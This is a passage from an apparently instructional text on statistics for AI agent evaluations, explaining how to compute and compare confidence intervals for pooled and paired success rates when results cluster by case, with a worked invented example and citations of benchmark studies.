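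A different harness can change the results too. *AgentHPOBench* compared its own harness with the command-line tools that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their models. On its main scale, where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 reaches the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 in the benchmark's harness and 0.332 in Anthropic's, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.305 in the benchmark's harness and 0.266 in OpenAI's. Part of each gap may be run noise. Both models did better in their own companies' tools on another of the benchmark's measures, which compares final results directly with published ones. An evaluator needs new runs to learn how a model would perform in a different harness or how its successor would perform.

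## Computing an interval for a rate pooled over models

The methods in this section suit the most common target, in which the models are fixed and the cases are a sample from a wider source. They all measure how much results vary from one case to the next, so they work only if cases are defined broadly enough to be independent.

### A t interval on case averages

The simplest method turns the whole table into one number per case:

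1. Average all the records of each case, over models and attempts.
2. Average these n case averages to get the pooled rate.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the case averages, dividing by n − 1, and divide it by √n to get the standard error.
4. Multiply the standard error by the value for 95% from the t distribution with n − 1 *degrees of freedom*, and go that far either side of the pooled rate.

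The t distribution replaces the normal distribution because the standard deviation is an estimate. With few cases, that estimate is often too small, and a larger multiplier compensates. The multiplier is 2.20 for 12 cases and 2.01 for 50, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of cases grows.

In the invented table of 12 cases and four models, the case averages are 100% for cases 1 to 4, 75% for cases 5 and 6, 50% for case 7, 25% for cases 8 to 10, and 0% for cases 11 and 12. Their mean is 56.25% and their standard deviation is 40.1 points, so the standard error is 40.1/√12, or 11.6 points.

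| | Treating records as independent | Treating cases as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 48 records | 12 cases |
| Standard error | 7.2 points | 11.6 points |
| Multiplier | 1.96 | 2.20 |
| 95% interval | 42% to 70% | 31% to 82% |

The design effect is (11.6/7.2)², or 2.6. Setting 1 + 3ρ equal to 2.6 gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.54, and 48/2.6 gives an effective sample size of about 18. (The earlier estimate of 2.7 measured each record against its own model's rate instead of the pooled rate.)

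The analyst can compute this interval without estimating ρ. If each model had made five attempts per case, each case average would cover 20 records, and the spread of the averages would reflect agreement both between repeats and between models.

### The cluster-robust formula

The same standard error can come directly from the list of records. Miller gives a formula that starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of records in the same case. With N records in total and a pooled rate of p̂, it is essentially

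SE² = (1/N²) × [ sum of (record − p̂)² + sum of (record i − p̂)(record j − p̂) ]

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different records within a case, so each pair counts twice. These *cross-products* are positive when two records of a case fall on the same side of the pooled rate and negative when they fall on opposite sides. Here are three of the 12 cases, with p̂ = 0.5625:

| Case | Results | Squares | Cross-products | Total |
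|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.77 | 2.30 | 3.06 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.02 | −0.95 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.27 | 3.80 | 5.06 |
| All 12 cases | | 11.81 | 16.44 | 28.25 |

Dividing the sum of the squares alone by 48² and taking the square root gives 7.2 points, the record-level standard error. Including the cross-products gives 11.1 points. Case 7 adds almost nothing because two of the four models succeeded, which is close to the overall rate. Case 11 adds the most because all four models failed.

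The usual correction for a small number of cases multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1). Here that is 12/11, which raises 11.1 points to 11.6, the same figure the case averages give. With this correction, the two methods are algebraically identical when every case has the same number of records. Both should use the t multiplier for the interval.

### The case bootstrap

The *case bootstrap* replaces the formula with simulation:

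1. Make a list of the case identifiers.
2. Draw n cases from the list at random, with replacement. Each drawn case brings all its records, from every model and every attempt. A case drawn twice brings them twice.
3. Compute the pooled rate from the drawn records, exactly as for the original table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the 95% interval. Their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error.

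Drawing a separate set of cases for each model is an easy mistake. In the invented table, it lowers the standard error from 11.1 points to 6.8, because a hard case can appear often for one model and rarely for another, so the draws no longer preserve the agreement between models.

The 12-case table is small enough to work out the bootstrap distribution exactly. The percentiles fall at 17 and 37 successes out of 48, so the interval runs from 35% to 77%. This is narrower than the t interval of 31% to 82%, even though both methods treat the case as the unit.

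The number of draws matters less than the number of cases. With a standard error of 11 points, the ends of the interval move by about 0.9 points between reruns with 1,000 draws each, and by about 0.3 points with 10,000. Saving the random seed is still worthwhile. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, used 20,000 draws but notes that the original seeds for one comparison are unavailable, so that comparison's interval can no longer be reproduced exactly.

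Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. That seems right for a complete table, where the t interval takes one line of code and needs no simulation. The bootstrap is more useful when the statistic is a ratio, a median or an average of several subscores, because the same five steps work for all of them.

Some analysts add a second stage and resample the records within each drawn case. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) did this with groups of conversations, and its intervals were roughly 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling single conversations. For a pooled rate, the second stage is unnecessary because resampling whole cases already accounts for run noise. It would also redraw the models within each case, when they are supposed to be fixed.

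### Unequal numbers of records

When some cases have more records than others, the pooled rate depends on the weighting. The t interval on case averages gives each case equal weight, while the cluster-robust formula and the bootstrap above give each record equal weight.

No model solved cases 11 and 12. Suppose the evaluator therefore has all four models attempt each of them three more times, and every attempt fails. The table now has 72 records. The average over cases is still 56.25%, but the share of successful records has dropped to 27/72, or 37.5%. The models are no worse than before, and the share dropped only because cases 11 and 12 now make up more of the records.

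Weighting by case is therefore better when the number of records per case reflects budget or convenience. Weighting by record makes sense when that number is itself meaningful, as when each case is a customer and its records are that customer's requests. The record-weighted rate then estimates the share of requests that the agents handle successfully.

The numerator and denominator of a record-weighted rate both depend on which cases are in the sample, so step 3 of the bootstrap must recompute both. In the extended table, a resample that includes cases 11 and 12 four times in total has 96 records, and one that includes neither has 48. Recomputing the ratio for each resample gives a standard error of about 15 points. Dividing every resampled count of successes by the original 72 would give 7.4 points, about half the correct figure. The cluster-robust formula also gives about 15 points, and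 it needs no adjustment because it measures deviations from the pooled rate.

Published studies use both kinds of weighting. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) resamples tasks, keeping all of each task's results together, and recomputes a mean that weights each result equally. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* resamples whole episodes, with all their questions, and recomputes an average that weights six kinds of task equally. Both studies compared conditions, but the same resampling works for a single rate.

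### Missing runs

Missing runs also make the run counts unequal, and they can bias the rate, because agents are more likely to time out or crash on hard cases and weaker models may do so more often. If a server outage removed records at random, the analyst could ignore the missing records and lose only some precision.

Suppose model D's runs on cases 8 to 12 are missing from the original table. All five were failures. The result now depends on how the analyst handles the gap:

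| Treatment | Pooled rate |
|---|---|
| Complete table | 56% |
| Average the case averages that remain | 58% |
| Pool the 43 records that remain | 63% |
| Keep only cases that all four models completed | 86% |

For a pooled rate, dropping incomplete cases is the worst choice here because it removes all the hard cases, even though it keeps the comparison between models fair. No resampling method, including the bootstrap, would reveal the problem, because resampling can only draw from the records it is given.

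If a user would experience a missing run as a failure, as with a timeout, the analyst should score it 0. Otherwise it helps to compute the rate twice, counting all the missing runs first as failures and then as successes. In this example, that gives 56% and 67%. If the two rates are far apart, the missing runs deserve more attention than the sampling interval.

Leaving out a model also changes the target. *DMAIC-Bench* tests whether agents working on industrial quality problems stop an analysis when a preliminary check shows it is invalid. Experts reviewed reports from 11 of its 13 agents, because the other two had not finished their runs when the review began. Those two had the lowest rates of stopping correctly in the automatic scoring, at 10% and 13%, so the experts' results may be somewhat better than they would have been for all 13 agents.

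### How few cases are too few

*DMAIC-Bench* also shows that a large number of records can still leave a wide interval. Its 97 tasks come from 15 industrial cases. Each of the 13 agents faced 52 decisions where it should have stopped or changed course, 676 in total, and the agents chose correctly in 19% of them. Treating the decisions as independent would give an interval of 16% to 22%. The case bootstrap gives 8% to 30%, and the t interval gives 7% to 31%. The implied design effect is about 14, so the 676 decisions carry about as much information as roughly 50 independent ones.

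With so few cases, the percentile bootstrap is too narrow for two reasons. It does not correct the variance by n/(n − 1), and its percentiles behave like a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the larger t value. The cost is easy to calculate if the case averages follow a normal distribution:

| Cases | t multiplier | Bootstrap width as a share of the t interval | Coverage of the 95% bootstrap interval |
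|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 63% | 85% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 85% | 91% |
| 15 | 2.14 | 88% | 92% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 94% | 94% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 97% | 94% |

*DMAIC-Bench* checked the coverage of its intervals by simulating cases that matched the real ones in size and success rate. The percentile interval contained the true rate 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15, the same as in the table. The cluster-robust t interval contained it 93% to 95% of the time. Nearly all of the bootstrap's shortfall in coverage therefore comes from the missing corrections, and switching to the t interval removes most of it.

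In practice the difference may be modest. In the expert review of 40 decisions from 12 cases, agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports an estimated 47% of the time. The percentile interval is 31% to 61%, and the t interval is 30% to 64%, which would lead to the same conclusion. But the correction takes almost no effort, and with five or six cases it is large. An analyst who needs the bootstrap for a complicated statistic can keep most of the benefit by multiplying the bootstrap standard error by √(n/(n − 1)) and then by the t value.

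*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the standard methods. It simulated tests with five questions in each of 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups, with 20,000 datasets of each size. With few groups, the intervals from both clustered standard errors and a clustered bootstrap missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size.

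In that method, each case has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1) with mean θ and concentration d. The number of successes in a case then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), so a small d means strong agreement within cases. Before seeing any data, the method treats all values of θ as equally likely and gives d an average of 1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The interval takes four steps:

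1. Draw thousands of pairs of θ and d from these prior distributions.
2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed successes in every case.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ.

The result is a *credible interval*, which contains θ with 95% probability if the statistical model and the priors are right. To compute one for a pooled rate, the analyst enters each case's total successes across all models. This assumes that every model has the same chance of success on a given case, which is clearly wrong for models as different as A and D. The error tends to make the interval too wide.

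The Bayesian method had two advantages in the simulation. First, the true values came from the same distributions that the method assumed as its priors, although in further tests with mismatched priors its coverage generally remained no worse than that of the standard methods. Second, the intervals based on clustered standard errors used the normal multiplier, 1.96. The simulation did not test a t interval with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups, which the results from *DMAIC-Bench* suggest would have done much better. The simulation is therefore good evidence against using 1.96 with only a handful of cases, but weaker evidence that the analyst needs a Bayesian method.

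Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, again based on simulations. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, a cutoff that the paper describes as only loosely informed by those simulations. The invented table has 12 cases, so it would have no interval under that rule. A reader still learns more from "56%, with an interval of 31% to 82%" than from "56%" alone, because the width of the interval shows how uncertain an estimate from 12 cases is.

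No interval method can compensate for having too few cases to estimate how strongly records from the same case agree. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from a store of notes and write their answers back into it. Each random seed set the topic and a planted false answer for all five models, so each seed was one case. In one condition, differences between seeds seemed to account for 2.0% of the variance when there were three seeds, but accounted for 68.8% when there were nine. All five models ended with mostly false notes on four of the nine topics and mostly true notes on the other five.

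The design effect was 3.75, so the 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones. After three seeds, someone measuring the correlation would have found almost no correlation and might have treated the runs as independent. This is another reason to choose the unit based on how the benchmark was built.

### When two methods disagree

In one example from the same study, two reasonable methods give different answers. Chen and colleagues ran agents on 36 real facts, with ten runs per fact. Most runs ended with the store either nearly all true or nearly all false. Runs whose store had collected several different false answers ended in between more often (5 of 41 runs) than the others did (6 of 311), a difference of 10.3 percentage points. Although this is a difference between two groups of runs rather than a pooled rate, runs that share a fact pose the same problem.

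| Method | Standard error | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Treat runs as independent | 5.2 | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Scale by the design effect | 6.7 | −2.9 to 23.5 |
| Resample the 36 facts | about 6.0 | 0.6 to 24.1 |

The correlation within facts was 0.077, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.077 = 1.69. Scaling the standard error by √1.69 gives an interval that includes zero. A bootstrap that resamples whole facts gives an interval that excludes zero, with 2.0% of the 20,000 resamples at or below zero. Chen and colleagues prefer the bootstrap, which they describe as the sampling distribution of the statistic they computed, and they call the design effect a rule of thumb.

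The first part of this reasoning is sound. The formula 1 + 9ρ applies to a rate averaged over all ten runs of each fact. It does not account for how the 41 unusual runs are spread over the facts, or for how much of a fact's influence cancels when both kinds of run occur on it. The bootstrap accounts for both automatically.

But the bootstrap only estimates the sampling distribution, here from 36 facts and 11 runs with the outcome of interest. Two facts account for most of those outcomes. Each is absent from about 36% of resamples, and both are absent from about 13%. The bootstrap interval is also asymmetric, extending 9.7 points below the estimate and 13.8 above. A symmetric t interval with the same standard error would run from about −2 to 22 and include zero. Some asymmetry is reasonable when an outcome is rare, but 11 outcomes are too few to determine the lower end to within half a point.

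The choice of bootstrap was defensible, but the conclusion that it "decides" the question was not. Chen and colleagues nearly concede this when they warn that one more fact like those two would undo the result. All three intervals have a lower end near zero, so the difference is probably real but poorly established.

*The Organization of Inference* (2026) handles a similar conflict better. For one comparison, resampling tasks gave an interval from −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero. A sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference to see what chance alone would produce, gave a p-value of 0.056. The paper reports both results and calls the finding borderline. Choosing the main method before seeing the results also helps, because it prevents anyone from picking whichever interval excludes zero.

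### Mixed models

A *mixed model* describes how the results arise instead of only measuring their spread. In its simplest form, it gives each model an ability and each case an ease:

log-odds of success = ability of the model + ease of the case

Each model's ability is a fixed quantity. The ease of a case is a *random effect*, meaning that the analysis treats it as a draw from a distribution, usually a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation estimated from the data. The analysis accounts for agreement among the records of a case by giving them all the same ease.

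To get a pooled rate for new cases, the analyst has to average the predicted chance of success over the models and over the whole distribution of ease. Setting the ease to zero gives the rate on a typical case instead, and the two rates can differ a lot. Suppose a model's log-odds of success on a typical case are 1, which is a 73% chance. If the standard deviation of ease is 2.41, as Hardy and colleagues estimated for agent tasks, the model's average success rate over all cases is about 64%.

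#### What the extra structure gains

Mixed models can handle unequal and missing records. In the earlier example with five missing runs, a mixed model would estimate from the other records that D is weak and that cases 8 to 12 are hard, and would predict that D fails most of those cases. This works if ability and ease explain which runs are missing, but not if, say, an agent's runs go missing precisely when that agent is doing badly.

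*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a framework of this kind developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The framework fits Bayesian models with several levels, such as attempts within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within an evaluation. Through *partial pooling*, it moves estimates for groups with little data towards the overall average but hardly changes estimates for groups with plenty of data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

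A Bayesian fit can also give the probability that a rate exceeds some limit. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer who would be concerned if a model answered more than 25% of a test of dangerous capabilities correctly. The probability that the true rate exceeds 25% would be almost the same whether the observed rate was 24.9% or 25.1%, so it makes little sense to treat the first as harmless and the second as risky.

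Their argument against simpler methods is less convincing for a pooled rate. They argue that averaging the data before a t-test discards the variation between repeats and makes overconfident estimates more likely. Averaging does hide how much of the variation comes from repeats, but the t interval still includes run noise. If the table is complete, averaging also loses no information about the standard error.

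Mixed models gave NIST narrower intervals and also let it separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems were more consistent within each problem than results on the logic problems, but varied more between problems. The intraclass correlation is therefore higher for the table problems, and a pooled rate from the same number of questions would be less precise.

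#### What it assumes

The simple model above assumes that a case that is harder for one model is harder for all of them by the same amount. Real models have particular strengths, so their results vary more than this allows. In the 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek account for this extra variation by adding a beta-binomial distribution with one extra parameter. This greatly improved the fit on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of agents barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty.

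A beta-binomial model also fit better in two other agent evaluations. *HoF-Bench* (2026), in which agents search for each known software vulnerability several times, compared versions of its statistical model by how well they predicted held-out results. The beta-binomial version beat the plain one by 155 units on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 21. Predictions did not improve further when the model allowed some vulnerabilities to separate strong agents from weak ones better than others. UK AISI's *HiBayES* page reports that a beta-binomial model also fit better on GAIA, where agents either always or never solved many of the tasks.

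An analysis that uses a beta distribution does not necessarily account for shared difficulty. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of beta distributions for evaluations with small budgets, but lists as a limitation that it does not account for question difficulty shared between results. Using such a method to pool several models' results on the same cases would repeat the record-level mistake of treating those results as independent.

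Mixed models also take more work. Luettgau and colleagues describe a t-test as a single line of code, while their own approach requires the analyst to choose priors, run a simulation and check that it has settled on a stable answer. Arawjo says such models are hard to fit to small evaluations. In the invented table, the analyst would have to estimate four abilities and the spread of ease from 12 cases. In six of those cases, the models either all succeeded or all failed, so the priors would largely determine how easy or hard those six appear to be.

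For a complete table, the t interval on case averages is therefore the better default. A mixed model can supplement it when records are badly unbalanced or the analyst wants to know where the variation comes from. If the mixed model's interval is much narrower, the extra precision comes from its assumptions about cases that nobody has tested, and the analyst should check how much the interval changes under a different distribution of ease or a different prior.

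## Comparing two models on the same cases

When the same tasks are hard for every model, that shared difficulty adds uncertainty to a rate pooled over models, but it largely cancels in the difference between two models' rates. Agreement between models therefore makes a comparison more precise, and applying a correction designed for pooled rates makes its interval too wide.

### Why agreement between models now helps

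Let A and B be two models' scores on a randomly drawn case. With n independent cases,

Var(difference in average scores) = [ Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ] / n

If each model had attempted a separate set of cases, the covariance would be zero and only the first two terms would remain. Using the same cases reduces the variance only because the models tend to do well or badly on the same ones. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs.

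Suppose both models' results on n cases have variance σ² and correlation ρ. The variance of their pooled success rate is σ²(1 + ρ)/(2n), and the variance of the difference between their success rates is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The table shows the standard errors for 50 cases and a success rate of 50%.

| Correlation between the models | Standard error of their pooled rate | Standard error of their difference |
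|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The benefit of pairing depends on both models receiving the same task in the same state. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that two runs can share a task's name but differ in the files, the environment or the grader, in which case subtracting one score from the other no longer removes the effect of the task's difficulty. For example, in *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. They ran 19 agents on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained over 7 points more than the general trend, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Subtracting one agent's score on 2.0 from another's on 2.1 would therefore mix the agents' abilities with the effects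 of the repairs.

### The paired interval

The calculation is the same as the t interval for a pooled rate, except that each case contributes a paired difference, d, instead of an average over all the models. If a model made several attempts at a case, its score there is their average. With d̄ as the average of the n differences,

SE = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

In the invented table of 12 cases, model A solved nine and model D solved four. The paired difference is 1 in cases 5 to 9 and 0 in the other seven, so the average difference is 5/12, or 41.7 percentage points. The variance is 0.205 for A's results and 0.242 for D's, and the covariance is 0.091. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of √(0.447/12), or 19.3 points. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances reduces it to √(0.265/12), or 14.9 points. With a multiplier of 2.20, the paired interval runs from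 about 9 to 74 points.

If some tasks are related, the differences need clustering too. Miller's formula first adds up the deviations within each group of related tasks, then squares the totals:

SE = (1/n) × √( sum over groups of [ sum of (d − d̄) within the group ]² )

Suppose again that cases 1 and 2 are versions of one task, as are cases 3 and 4, and so on. A beats D on both versions of two tasks and on one version of a third. The formula gives a standard error of 18.3 points, or 20.1 with the usual correction for a small number of groups. With six groups the multiplier is 2.57, so the interval becomes −10 to 93 points and now includes zero. Shared difficulty still cancels, but if A is especially strong on one kind of task, that advantage appears in every version of the task and does not cancel.

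Sometimes the grouping makes little difference. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents inside a game engine, found that clustering tasks by the game world they share raised standard errors by only 6% on average.

### When an interval and an exact test disagree

For single pass-or-fail attempts, many papers use an exact test instead of a t interval. The test uses only the *discordant* cases, which one model solved and the other did not. If the models were equally good, each discordant case would be equally likely to favour either one. This is the sign test, also called the exact McNemar test when results are pass-or-fail.

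A and D have five discordant cases, and all five favour A. If each case were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, so p = 0.0625. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, although the t interval excludes zero and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017.

The two methods disagree because 12 cases are too few for the t interval's approximation. The t interval assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, but the 12 differences here are five ones and seven zeros. A bootstrap has the same weakness to a greater degree. No case in the table favours D, so no resample can either, and the percentile interval runs from 17 to 67 points.

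With five discordant cases, the exact test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no result on those cases could have been significant at the 0.05 level. A sixth discordant case in A's favour would have lowered the p-value to 0.031. A is probably the better model, but because one more case could have changed the verdict, the test is a weak basis for a claim in either direction.

Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test agree when there are many discordant cases. If one model wins W₁ of them and the other wins W₂, both methods approximately compare (W₁ − W₂)/√(W₁ + W₂) with a normal distribution. A 5–0 split and a 15–5 split both give 2.24, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.025. The exact p-values are 0.063 for the first split and 0.041 for the second, so the approximation is still noticeably off with 20 discordant cases.

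When models attempt each case several times, a case can be partly solved, so the comparison needs a different method. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, used the exact McNemar test where each case had one run. Where each condition had three runs, it averaged them for each case and bootstrapped the paired differences over cases. Entering the three runs into a McNemar test as separate pairs would have counted each case three times.

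### A correction in the wrong direction

The design effect of 2.6 applies to the pooled rate, not to every standard error from the same table. For A against D, applying it would multiply the unpaired figure of 19.3 points by √2.6, giving about 31 points, while the correct figure is 14.9. The unpaired figure is already too large because it ignores the fact that both models attempted the same cases. The design effect enlarges it further because the models tend to agree on those cases, but that agreement should reduce it.

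Żatuchin avoided this mistake in the study of which professionals models recommend. All four models answered all 120 prompts, so to compare the models, Żatuchin treated each prompt as a *block*, a set of results to compare only with one another. According to the paper, the usual design effect "would correct in the wrong direction".

For the test, Żatuchin randomly shuffled each prompt's 20 outcomes among the model labels and recomputed how much the models' overall rates differed. Repeating this 20,000 times shows how large the differences would be if the choice of model had no effect on any prompt's answers. A prompt that rarely produces a name keeps the same number of names in every shuffle, so differences between prompts cannot create a difference between models.

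When comparing A and D, shuffling the labels within each case is equivalent to the sign test. Swapping the labels changes nothing on the seven cases where the two models' results match. The five cases where they differ allow 32 equally likely arrangements, two of which are as one-sided as the observed result.

The four models in the naming study differed far more than they did in the shuffled data (p < 0.0001). The closest pair was Grok 4.5, which named someone in 38.0% of answers, and Perplexity Sonar Pro, at 34.0%. A related test, which compares two models within each prompt and then combines the results across prompts, gave z = 1.80 and p = 0.071 for this pair. The table compares that result with what two other analyses would have given for the same 4-point gap.

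| Treatment | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the variance by the pooled design effect of 5.9 | 6.7 points | 0.6 |
| Treat all answers as independent | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Compare within prompts | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Shuffling single answers within each prompt tests only whether the models behave identically on these 120 prompts. If Grok did better on some prompts and Perplexity on others, their gap on new prompts would vary more than it does across the shuffles. A t interval on the 120 paired differences would account for this and probably be somewhat wider, so none of these methods establishes Grok's lead over Perplexity.

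### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the paired interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can mislead. This happens with A and D in the invented table. The t interval for A alone runs from 46% to beyond 100%, and the one for D alone runs from 2% to 65%, an overlap of nearly 20 points.

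The overlap rule is too strict even without pairing. Suppose each model's interval extends a distance h on either side of its score. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 2h, but an unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.41h. If the models' results correlate at 0.5, a paired interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds h, which is half the gap the overlap rule requires.

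Intervals that do not overlap are better evidence of a difference, but only if they account for variation among the cases. The run-to-run intervals on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* did not account for this variation.

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard reports a separate margin for each entry, which is of little help in comparing two entries. GPT-5.5 in the Codex CLI harness scores 83.4% ± 2.2, and Claude 5 Fable in the Terminus 2 harness scores 80.4% ± 2.3. The ranges overlap, which leaves open whether the 3-point gap is real. The margins are also too small to describe performance on new tasks. Even if all of an entry's attempts were independent, with five on each of about 89 tasks, its 95% margin would be about 3.5 points.

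The missing quantity is the correlation between the two entries' task scores. If both standard errors cover new tasks, Miller's formula turns them into a paired one:

SE(difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation for each important pair.

### Can one error bar per model serve every pair?

Wang points out that it is impossible in general to give each model a single error bar that readers could combine for any comparison, because the noise in a paired difference depends on which two models are compared.

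Suppose two companies each have two closely related models, and all four models get the same score on a benchmark of 100 cases. Two models from the same company get different results on 4 cases, and two from different companies get different results on 40. The paired standard error of the difference in scores is then √4/100, or 2 points, within a company and √40/100, or 6.3 points, between companies. If one error bar per model worked for every comparison, the squares of any two models' bars would add up to the squared standard error of their difference. The sum of all four squared bars would then be 4 + 4 = 8 if we add the two pairs within companies, but 40 + 40 = 80 if we pair each model with one from the other company, so no set of bars works for every pair.

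Wang's reply to this objection is that real language models rarely behave like that, so accuracy alone usually predicts the paired noise well. The explanation assumes that two models with similar scores have the same chance, u, of solving a given question, and that u follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is their overall accuracy. This distribution puts most questions near 0 or 1. Independent runs then give

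Var(A − B) = 2 × average of u(1 − u) = p(1 − p)

If two models have similar scores and their results on the same cases have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between their results on a case equals the variance of one model's single result. As a rule of thumb, the gap between their scores is then significant if it exceeds the ordinary 95% margin of either one.

The rule does fairly well on *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on 110 tasks, so an ordinary standard error is at most 4.8 points. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 at its "high" setting disagreed on 29 tasks, which implies a paired standard error of 4.8 points. The "high" and "xhigh" settings of GPT-5.5 disagreed on only 17, which implies 3.7 points, so the rule would be somewhat too cautious for that comparison.

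A single error bar for all pairs of models is less reliable when evaluators average many attempts. Run-to-run noise makes closely related models disagree on single attempts, and averaging removes most of that noise. *OpenGameEval* ran 13 models 16 times on each of 84 tasks. The smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting was 9.2 points for the median pair and ranged from 6.2 to 11.7 points across the 78 pairs. The corresponding paired standard errors ranged from 2.2 to 4.2 points. That range is too wide for one error bar, so the analyst should compute the paired interval for each comparison.

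Wang also found exceptions to the rule with single attempts. Multiple-choice tests depart from it when models score near chance, and two pairs of systems on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because one system filtered existing outputs instead of generating new ones.

### Many comparisons at once

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and an analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The probability of at least one false finding would be about 60%.

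*Holm's method* limits the probability of one or more false findings to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that comparison and all later ones count as unresolved. The invented table has six pairs of models, so if the t-test's p-value of 0.017 for A against D is the smallest of the six, it becomes 0.10 after adjustment.

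*GameEngineBench* applied Holm's method to all 55 pairs of its 11 configurations. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting did not, and Opus 4.8 solved 5 that Fable 5 did not. The exact p-value for this pair is 0.0025. Twenty-seven pairs had smaller p-values, so Holm's method multiplies this one by 28, the number of pairs remaining, to give an adjusted p-value of 0.070.

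The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is more lenient than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false findings among the differences the analyst reports, while Holm's method limits the chance of reporting any false finding at all. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad survey of a leaderboard, where a few errors among many findings do little harm. Holm's method is safer when a single false finding could become the main result.

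A third method takes into account that comparisons on the same cases are related. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, shuffled agents' labels within each task, computed a paired t statistic for every pair of agents and recorded the largest from each shuffle. A difference in the original data counts only if its t statistic is large compared with these maxima. In simulations with ten equal agents, this procedure falsely split the agents into groups 3% to 6% of the time.

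#### Which correction a claim needs

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes that the claim being made should determine whether to correct an interval for multiple comparisons. An analyst who decided in advance to compare two particular agents can use an ordinary 95% interval, but one who calls an agent the best of ten has compared it with all the others and needs an interval that covers the whole family of comparisons.

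The choice between ordinary intervals and intervals that cover all pairs at once can change the result. Huang examined the 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving each software repository equal weight. With ordinary intervals and a minimum gap of 2 points, five pairs had a stable winner. With intervals that covered all 45 pairs at once, every interval included zero.

Dong and colleagues likewise found no significant difference among the top ten on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.0. They argue that the test is not weak, because it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. But the top ten on SWE-bench Verified span only 3.6 points, and the test would probably have missed real gaps of that size.

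Other benchmarks separate most pairs of models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairwise differences remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two were between models adjacent in the ranking. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared eight agents on 265 vulnerability-detection tasks. The top four did not differ significantly from one another even before correction, and the next three did not differ significantly from one another after correction. Every other pair had a p-value below 0.001. Merging tasks from the same code change did not resolve the leader's comparisons with the rest of the top four.

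#### The score of whichever model came first

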